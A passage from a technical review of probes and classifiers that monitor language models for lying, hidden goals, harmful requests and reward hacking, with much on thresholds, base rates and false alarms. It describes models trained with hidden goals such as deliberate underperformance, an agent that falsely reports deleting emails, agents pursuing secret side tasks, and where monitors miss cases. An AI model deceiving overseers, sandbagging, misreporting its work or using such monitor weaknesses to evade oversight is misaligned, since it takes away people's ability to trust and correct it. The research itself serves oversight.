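| Neural-network ensemble | Last | A small two-layer network per layer, with the results averaged | 6.3 million |
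| Covariance probe | Final user and assistant turn | Compresses all six layers at each token to 64 numbers, then classifies from their averages and from how they vary together across tokens | 3.2 million |
| Axial probe | Final user and assistant turn | A small transformer that attends across tokens, then across layers | 7.3 million |

One test used AI agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, a secret instruction to complete a harmful side task. After each action, the probes read the answer "No" to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the four designs had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the linear ensemble reached 0.89, the neural-network ensemble 0.94, and the covariance and axial probes 0.98. About half of the improvement over the linear ensemble therefore came from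 using non-linear probes at the same token, and the rest came from the two designs that read more tokens.

These lies were prompted, and the probed model has the secret instruction in its context. A probe that detected only the instruction would still make many errors, because harmless steps before the side task begins are also labelled as negatives.

The linear ensemble also did worse than the axial probe when a hint made a model change an answer it had given ten times out of ten without it. At a threshold set on the training data, the linear and neural-network ensembles caught at most 42% of these lies when the model's reasoning was removed. The axial probe caught 53% to 97% on all but the two weakest models, with false-positive rates of 0% to 7%.

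The four designs did about equally well on politically sensitive questions, to which models developed in China sometimes give false answers. With the added question, every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion parameters or more. The models gave these false answers without being prompted to, so the result is encouraging for probes trained mostly on artificial data. But the honest answers for each model came from only 2 to 22 questions, so a probe could do well partly by telling the questions apart. Hollinsworth and colleagues also left out the 81% to 92% of answers that were neither clearly false nor fully truthful.

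### Denials of a hidden goal

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran the closest comparison with the Institute's study. They used seven of its organisms, all based on Qwen 3.6 27B, and added an eighth, which recommends a fictional company called Bird Labs to business customers who ask about renting computer chips. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal, which it would be lying to deny, and about the others' goals, which it could honestly deny.

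They removed the written reasoning, added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and took the difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No". For comparison, they used the model's log probabilities for the reply, $\log p(\text{No}) - \log p(\text{Yes})$, without a probe. The table gives AUROCs.

| Hidden behaviour | Linear ensemble | Axial probe | Model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
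| Recommending Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Protecting animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Inventing citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promoting itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assuming a male user | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assuming a female user | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Underperforming in maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The axial probe reached 90.4% to 99.7% on five of the eight organisms. The smaller linear ensemble did nearly as well overall, with a median of 0.90 compared with 0.91 for the axial probe.

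The model's own probabilities also had a median of 0.91, and did much better than the axial probe on the two gender organisms. They can help distinguish lies from honest denials even if the model always answers "Yes", because it might put 99.9% on "Yes" after an honest denial and 98% after a lie. A developer who can already see these probabilities would therefore gain little from a probe on these organisms. But on the political questions, the probabilities scored only 0.70 to 0.96 for the Qwen models.

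In 2026, a similar method won the contest for detectors with access to the model's internals at Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection competition. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026), the winner scored the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

The Bird Labs organism provides the cleanest test of whether a probe detects more than the words of a denial. It has its goal only when the system prompt labels the user a business customer. With free users it behaves normally, so the same denial is true. The axial probe separated denials of this goal from denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 for business customers and 0.745 for free users. A perfect lie detector would score 0.5 for free users, because none of those denials is a lie. Some of the probe's score must therefore come from the subject of the question or from a trace of the goal that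 remains with free users.

The low score for underperforming in maths could mean that the probe failed, or that the model doesn't represent itself as having this goal when asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues favour the second explanation. This model tends to reason "I am trained to underperform" instead of "I underperform". When they put a maths question and the model's wrong answer earlier in the conversation, the AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

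But the wrong answer also puts evidence of the behaviour into the text, which makes the test the easier kind that FIBS trains for. The model's own probabilities scored 0.72 without this help. An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, scored 0.80, so the activations contained some information that the probe missed.

### Why the two studies disagree

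Comparing a balanced accuracy of 0.52 with an AUROC of 0.997 exaggerates the gap between the two studies, because only balanced accuracy depends on a threshold. The Institute's two probes each had a median AUROC of 0.75. Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran a closer comparison on the Institute's seven behaviours, using honest answers to control questions as negatives, as the Institute did. The AUROCs below for the Did-You-Lie probe are partly read off a chart.

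| Probe | Four general behaviours | Gender | Maths | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | About 0.74 | About 0.83 | About 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Linear probe on one layer, trained on FIBS | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Axial probe, trained on FIBS | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |

The middle row gives the range over four layers. At its worst layer, a linear probe trained on FIBS did no better than the Did-You-Lie probe. Its median was 0.11 higher at its best layer, though Hollinsworth and colleagues found that layer using the test data. The probe's design therefore explains between about half and all of the 0.19 gap. In the previous test, by contrast, the linear ensemble and the axial probe were nearly level, but the ensemble combined six layers and used the added question.

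The probes trained on FIBS also had the organism's reasoning, which states the hidden goal, in their context here. This could have helped the axial probe in particular, because it reads every token of the final turn. The studies also used different questions and slightly different models. Hollinsworth and colleagues have not separated these remaining factors, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the 163,016 transcripts. More data did help in the agent tests, where AUROC was still rising when the full dataset was used.

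### Different kinds of lie

How well a probe detects lying can depend more on the kind of lie than on the probe. Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues showed this with Liars' Bench (2025), a collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. Its seven datasets differ in why the model lies and what it lies about. On most of them, probes trained on instructed pairs had close to chance balanced accuracy when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary replies.

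In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared methods on four of the datasets using Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They trained the probes partly on DolusChat, a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and read activations at about 20% and 66% of the model's depth. The last column gives the AUROC, after a follow-up question, of a probe trained on labelled examples from the test dataset itself.

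| What the model does | Logistic regression, 20% | Difference of means, 20% | Logistic regression, 66% | Difference of means, 66% | Trained on the same dataset, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuades the user of something false about itself | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
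| Denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.95 |

Logistic regression was clearly better than the difference of means only when the model lied about itself. No single layer or type of training lie was best for detecting every kind of lie. Training on omissions worked best for denials about hazardous questions, and training on the full mixture of lies was never best.

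On Gemma 2 27B, logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.48 on sparse-autoencoder features and 0.50 on ordinary activations. Both scores are at chance, so they are little evidence of which input is better. Liars' Bench has no answers from Gemma 2, so the model was probably processing another model's lies, which may not contradict its own beliefs.

The labels for wrong answers to hazardous questions are also doubtful. Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the samples from Llama-3.3-70B, and the checker rejected the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies. If those 34% were honest mistakes and scored like honest answers, even a perfect lie detector would have an AUROC of only $0.66 + 0.34/2 = 0.83$.

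An AUROC of 0.13 is further from chance than most of the successes in the table, so the probe must have responded strongly to something. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that the model represents a false denial of hazardous knowledge in the opposite way from an ordinary fabrication. Al Zami and colleagues offer a simpler explanation based on wording. In the samples from Llama-3.3-70B, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowing the answer, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. Flagging every denial as a lie would give an AUROC of 0.916, and flagging every other answer instead would give 0.084.

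This can also explain why the result depends so heavily on the layer. A probe trained on instructed pairs scored 0.12 at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, and one trained the same way scored 0.936 at layer 40. A simple denial detector scores close to the first value with one sign and close to the second with the sign reversed. Even the layer-40 probe caught none of the 139 lies at the 1% threshold.

Al Zami and colleagues held the wording fixed by comparing only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." Llama gave 78 of these as lies and 112 as honest denials. On this set, the layer-40 probe fell to 0.779. They also computed a difference-of-means direction between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, such as ones about private details of real places, with the same denial inserted after each. This direction reached 0.793, while only 2.5% of random directions exceeded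 0.733.

The difference of means also beat the random directions on Mistral, and narrowly on Qwen2.5-72B, but not on Gemma 3. These results call for caution because random directions can also separate the lies from the honest denials well. The lies and denials answer different questions, so their activations differ in topic as well as in what the model knows.

Al Zami and colleagues averaged Llama's activations separately for 12 deceptive and 13 honest characters it role-played, then subtracted one average from the other. Over five Liars' Bench datasets covering several kinds of lie, this difference of means had a mean AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.778 for logistic regression trained on instructed pairs at the same layer. On a separate set of lies collected by the UK AI Security Institute, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.977 and 0.971. On Qwen2.5-72B, the difference-of-means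 method scored below chance, with a mean AUROC of 0.441, even after the researchers changed the prompts so that Qwen stayed in character more often.

One could also train a separate probe for each kind of lie. Natarajan and colleagues tested this on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B. A probe trained on Apollo's default prompts had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and choosing the best of 23 specialised prompt pairs for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. On lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Part of the gain is luck, because they picked the best pair using the test results. When Cooney and colleagues trained Apollo's probe on these more varied prompts, its median balanced accuracy over 31 models was 0.81 instead of 0.84.

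### Lying in character

Role-play makes it harder to say which belief a lie contradicts. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count a model as lying when it plays a flat-earther and says that the Earth is flat, because this contradicts what it consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They argue that the user receives the same false information whatever the reason for it.

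They collected such falsehoods for 15 characters, including astrologers and medieval physicians, together with the true answers that each model gave as an ordinary assistant. In the first test, each answer came after its original system prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting that the model was in character. In the second, both answers came after the character's prompt. In the third, the true answer disobeyed the user's instructions and the false one obeyed them. For example, the user asks for $7 + 6$ in square brackets, and the true answer is "(13)" while the false one is "[11]". The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B, where 1 means that every true answer ranks as more truthful than every false one.

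| Probe | Original prompts | Both in character | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, trained on role-played deception | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on true and false statements, plus questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. On those questions, obedient answers are false. The probe's perfect score on the last test is unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, because they designed the training data to remove obedience as a cue. The improvement from 0.885 to 0.976 on answers given in character is better evidence, since the training data contained no such characters.

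The Did-You-Lie probe may have scored 0.328 because it correctly followed the beliefs of the character the model was playing, which wouldn't be a mistake about lying in the usual sense. The probe uses the model's activation at its answer to "Did you lie?", and a committed flat-earther who had said that the Earth is round would answer yes. This would also explain why, on Gemma 4 31B, the same probe was nearly perfect on the obedience test and two other tests for misleading cues but scored 0.171 on answers in character.

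Whether such a probe has failed depends on its purpose. A probe meant to protect users from false information should follow the ordinary assistant's beliefs, as the new one does. For a probe meant to find out whether a model is concealing something, the beliefs active in the conversation may matter more, and Bird Labs shows that one line of the system prompt can change these.

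## How useful are these classifiers when false alarms must be rare?

A deployed monitor scores far more harmless conversations than harmful ones, so even a 1% false-positive rate can mean that most of its alarms are false. A classifier can have this problem despite a high AUROC, because AUROC weights every pair of a positive and a negative example equally, and most of those pairs may be easy to rank.

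### A high AUROC with low recall

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. Each task puts the agent under pressure, such as a limit on its searches. In one run, a Gemini model used up its searches and deleted none of the emails the user wanted gone, but reported deleting them all. A language model compared the agents' reports with the record of their actions and labelled explicit false claims as falsification.

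Outside researchers can't access Gemini's activations, so Zhang and colleagues ran the finished transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, and fitted a logistic regression to its activations at layer 27. The activations therefore come from a model processing the false report rather than the model that wrote it. Each run's score is its highest token score. On Gemini's runs, the AUROC for falsification was 0.979, but recall at strict thresholds was low.

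| Share of neutral turns flagged | Falsifying runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

With only 37 positives, these figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the first is about 10% to 34%.

A simple bound shows why such a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good recall. Suppose a threshold gives a false-positive rate of $f$ and a recall of $R$. Every negative above the threshold then outranks every positive below it, so at least a share $f(1-R)$ of all pairs are in the wrong order:

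$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 1 - f(1-R).$$

A classifier can therefore have an AUROC of 0.979 and still have zero recall at a false-positive rate of 2.1%. In this test, that would happen if only six of the 295 honest runs scored higher than every deceptive run.

### Many chances for a false alarm

The false-positive rates in the table are per turn, while recall is per run, and a run has 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, at a rate of 1% per turn, 15% of honest runs would have at least one. But if the AUROC comes from the same run scores, the bound limits the true share to $0.021/(1-0.189)$, or 2.6%. In that case, either the false alarms are concentrated in a few runs, or the neutral turns used to set the threshold have higher scores than most turns in honest runs.

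*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) counted false alarms per task. An agent built on Qwen2.5-7B read a tool result containing a planted malicious instruction, and a probe predicted whether the agent would carry it out. The agent made ten attempts at each task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the task. If each safe attempt had an independent 5% chance of raising an alarm, about 40% of tasks with ten safe attempts would have a false alarm. A per-task limit on false alarms therefore requires a much stricter threshold than the same limit per attempt.

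The probe's AUROC over single attempts was 0.922, but at a threshold meant to give false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once. With so few tasks, the true recall could plausibly be as high as about 8%. The test was deliberately hard, with ten attempts per task, and a system that ran each task once could use a lower threshold.

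### Base rates

The share of alarms that are true is called precision. It depends on the recall $R$, the false-positive rate $F$ and the base rate $\pi$, which is the share of conversations that are positive:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Apollo's probe has a recall of 73.2% on Roleplaying (the corrected figure) at a 1% false-positive rate. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were deceptive, a probe with these rates would raise about 73 true alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision would be about 7%. The table gives precision at other base rates, with the same recall.

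| Positives among all conversations | Precision at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 89% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% | 88% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% | 42% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.7% | 7% |

The figures in the last column are optimistic, because a threshold strict enough for a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would lower recall. *AgentDecept* deliberately puts agents under pressure, and 11% of the runs in its test set were deceptive, so the precision measured there is a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

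Precision also depends on how hard the negatives are to tell from positives, whether or not a detector reads activations. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks, a threshold meant to catch 80% of them gave a precision of 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack caught. Precision was 11.7% with only ordinary negatives and 3.9% with only difficult ones.

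Whether a precision of 7% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. People could review the 1,072 flagged conversations in about 90 hours if each took five minutes. Automatically blocking them would be much harder to justify, because it would block 999 harmless conversations to stop 73 deceptive ones.

### Which negatives set the threshold

A threshold that flags 1% of one collection of harmless texts can flag far more or far less of another. Cooney and colleagues set their threshold on Alpaca, whose answers are usually short, but an agent's transcript can run to many thousands of tokens.

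Suppose token scores in harmless text are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and a threshold is set to flag 1% of harmless 20-token answers. If the probe averages the scores, that threshold is $2.33/\sqrt{20} = 0.52$. A threshold of 0.05 would give the same false-alarm rate on 2,000-token transcripts, so using 0.52 there misses positives that the lower threshold would catch. If the probe takes the maximum score instead, the threshold set on short answers is too low for the transcripts and flags 63% of the harmless ones, since $1 - 0.99^{100} = 0.63$. Agent transcripts also contain code and tool output, which can shift the scores at any length.

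*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports both errors in probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, chose each probe's threshold on short prompts, then tested it on long ones. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The first three columns of figures are false-positive rates, and the last three are the shares of attacks missed.

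| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts | Ordinary long prompts | Harmless security chats | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 75.4% | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
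| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.3% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The two linear probes have nearly the same false-positive rate on ordinary short prompts. On long prompts, averaging misses almost every attack, while taking the highest moving average raises false alarms more than tenfold. The 75.4% false-positive rate is for multi-turn chats that discuss security without becoming malicious. That test set was small (the percentages are consistent with 61 chats), but the difference from 1% is far too large to be due to chance.

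Hollinsworth and colleagues also got false alarms from their probes on long agent runs until they made the added question more specific. The obvious remedy is to set the threshold on harmless examples from the intended use, with the same lengths, tools and subjects, but this may not be enough. In Gao's agent experiment, thresholds meant to give false alarms on 10% of tasks gave them on 19% to 20% of test tasks, so it makes sense to check the rate again on later traffic.

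### How many negatives a threshold needs

Suppose we set the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless examples. The true false-positive rate then exceeds $\alpha$ only if all $m$ examples happened to miss the top-scoring share $\alpha$ of harmless cases, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^m$. To keep this probability below 5%, we need

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Highest acceptable false-positive rate | Harmless examples needed |
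|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers are minimums, and they don't measure recall. With so few examples, a single odd text sets the threshold, possibly above the scores of most positives. Larger samples allow a lower threshold with the same confidence.

Estimating a rate of 0.1% takes even more data. We would expect ten false alarms among 10,000 harmless conversations, but that count is compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%. With 100,000 conversations, the range narrows to roughly 0.08% to 0.12%.

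The examples must also be independent. A thousand turns from 20 conversations provide little more evidence than 20 independent examples if each conversation has its own topic and style. Another of Gao's experiments, on web agents, had only 23 independent harmless tasks, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm rate. The procedure therefore set no threshold, even though the probe's AUROC was 0.874.

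### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues selected a nonlinear probe. It feeds each token's activation from a layer halfway through the model into a small two-layer neural network. Ten attention heads then compute weighted averages within every window of ten tokens, and the highest averages determine the score. A short harmful passage can therefore raise the score of a very long prompt, while a single odd token has less influence than it would if the probe took the maximum over individual tokens.

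The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. An attention probe also trained on long prompts had a similar overall error but cost 22 times as much to train, because the activations didn't fit in the training hardware's memory.

The comparison may be unfair to linear probes. On separate public datasets, the same training procedure gave linear probes a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for ordinary logistic regression in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues attribute the gap to training settings they had tuned for larger probes.

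Each threshold was chosen to minimise a weighted error in which false alarms on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks. An earlier version gave missed attacks a fifth of their final weight. With that earlier weighting, the selected probe flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 16.7% of short attacks, compared with 0.7% and 8.6% under the final weighting. If one short request in a thousand were an attack, about 12% of the short requests flagged at the final threshold would be attacks.

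The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models in the comparison. Its overall error is close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the margins of error are wide. Its false-alarm rate of 1.2% on long ordinary prompts is also uncertain, because it is based on only ten false alarms in 812 prompts. The findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini, but these figures come from test sets and don't measure how often those probes are wrong on real traffic.

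### Passing suspicious cases to a larger model

A probe with low precision can still save most of the compute used for monitoring if a language model checks only the conversations it flags. Take the same 100,000 conversations, 100 of them deceptive. Suppose a probe with a low threshold flags 95% of the deceptive conversations and 5% of the others. The language model then has to check 5,090 conversations, about 5% of the traffic. If it correctly flags 90% of the deceptive conversations among these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it raises about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones, a precision of 63%.

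This example assumes that the language model can easily recognise the probe's false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 10% of them, 500 would remain and precision would fall to 15%. The two stages should therefore make different mistakes.

The second stage can't recover positives that the probe misses, so the probe's threshold should favour recall. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* is a weak alarm on its own, but it caught all 37 positives when it flagged 5% of neutral turns. It could be useful as a first stage if that recall holds on a larger test.

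Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the cases in between. This combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. The paper gives the share of prompts passed to Flash at the best setting as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

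### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage system that stops Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations from every layer and scores each token as Claude writes, so the system can stop a reply before it is complete.

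The training labels apply to whole exchanges, which creates a problem for a probe that scores every token. An exchange that ends in weapon instructions may begin harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to flag that beginning too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over the latest 16 tokens to get $\bar{s}_t$, and weight the loss at each token by how harmful it looks to the probe:

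$$L = \sum_t \alpha_t\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar{s}_t)\big), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{\bar{s}_t/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\bar{s}_u/\tau}}$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ is the label of the exchange and $\tau$ is 1. A token with an averaged score of 3 gets about 400 times the weight of one with a score of −3. The probe can therefore give low scores to the harmless beginning of a harmful exchange with almost no increase in the loss. In a harmless exchange, any high-scoring passage gets most of the weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the 16-token average because the moving average needs only one stored number.

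Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on synthetic exchanges labelled by a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that had been trained as a classifier. They tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get around Claude's safeguards, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the probe, nearly as few as against a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. Probes that used fewer layers did worse. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifier, even though both had the same false-positive rate on WildChat.

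The final system passes an exchange to a fine-tuned Haiku 4.5 classifier when the probe's score is above a threshold. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the probe and classifier helps because their scores on attacks were less correlated than those of two fine-tuned classifiers.

Cunningham and colleagues tested this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic in December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. Nobody labelled the traffic, so the 0.05% is a flag rate, not a measured false-positive rate. If harmful queries are rare, the system wrongly flagged at most about 0.05% of harmless ones. The flag rate doesn't determine recall or precision. For instance, if one query in 10,000 were harmful, precision could be anywhere up to 20%.

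The probe helped mainly by reducing computation. An all-layer probe on a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. An earlier two-stage system screened all traffic with a small language model, which accounted for 77% of the system's computation. The system with the probe needed about an eighth as much computation as the earlier two-stage system, and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier that read everything. The probe did not reduce refusals, since the two systems without the probe had refused 0.036% and 0.038% of queries, though the figures come from different periods and models.

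Human testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the system and found one method that got detailed answers to most of the eight target questions. Ordinary tests don't measure how accurate a detector is against a model optimised to defeat it.

### Goodfire's reward-hacking monitors

False alarms are less of a problem when the behaviour is common. A model is reward hacking when it satisfies the test it is scored on without doing the intended task. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks.

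Even a mediocre probe, with 70% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, would have 88% precision if half of all runs involved reward hacking, but only 0.7% if one run in a thousand did. The high base rates partly reflect a broad definition of reward hacking, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory. A narrower kind of cheating would be less common, so a monitor for it would need a stricter threshold.

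Goodfire computed its direction as a difference of means on simple synthetic code examples and built probes to detect this signal during a run. To check what the direction represents, the researchers searched for the internet texts that scored highest on it. One of these texts described how manufacturers might design computers to be fast only in speed tests. This supports the researchers' interpretation, but it also means that a passage can score high because it discusses cheating. An agent that reads such a passage without cheating might therefore set off a false alarm.

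Goodfire also reports that the probes catch cases missed by language models that read the agent's reasoning. The value of these extra alarms depends on how many are correct. Since the language models did not flag these cases, someone has to check the alarms against what the agent did.
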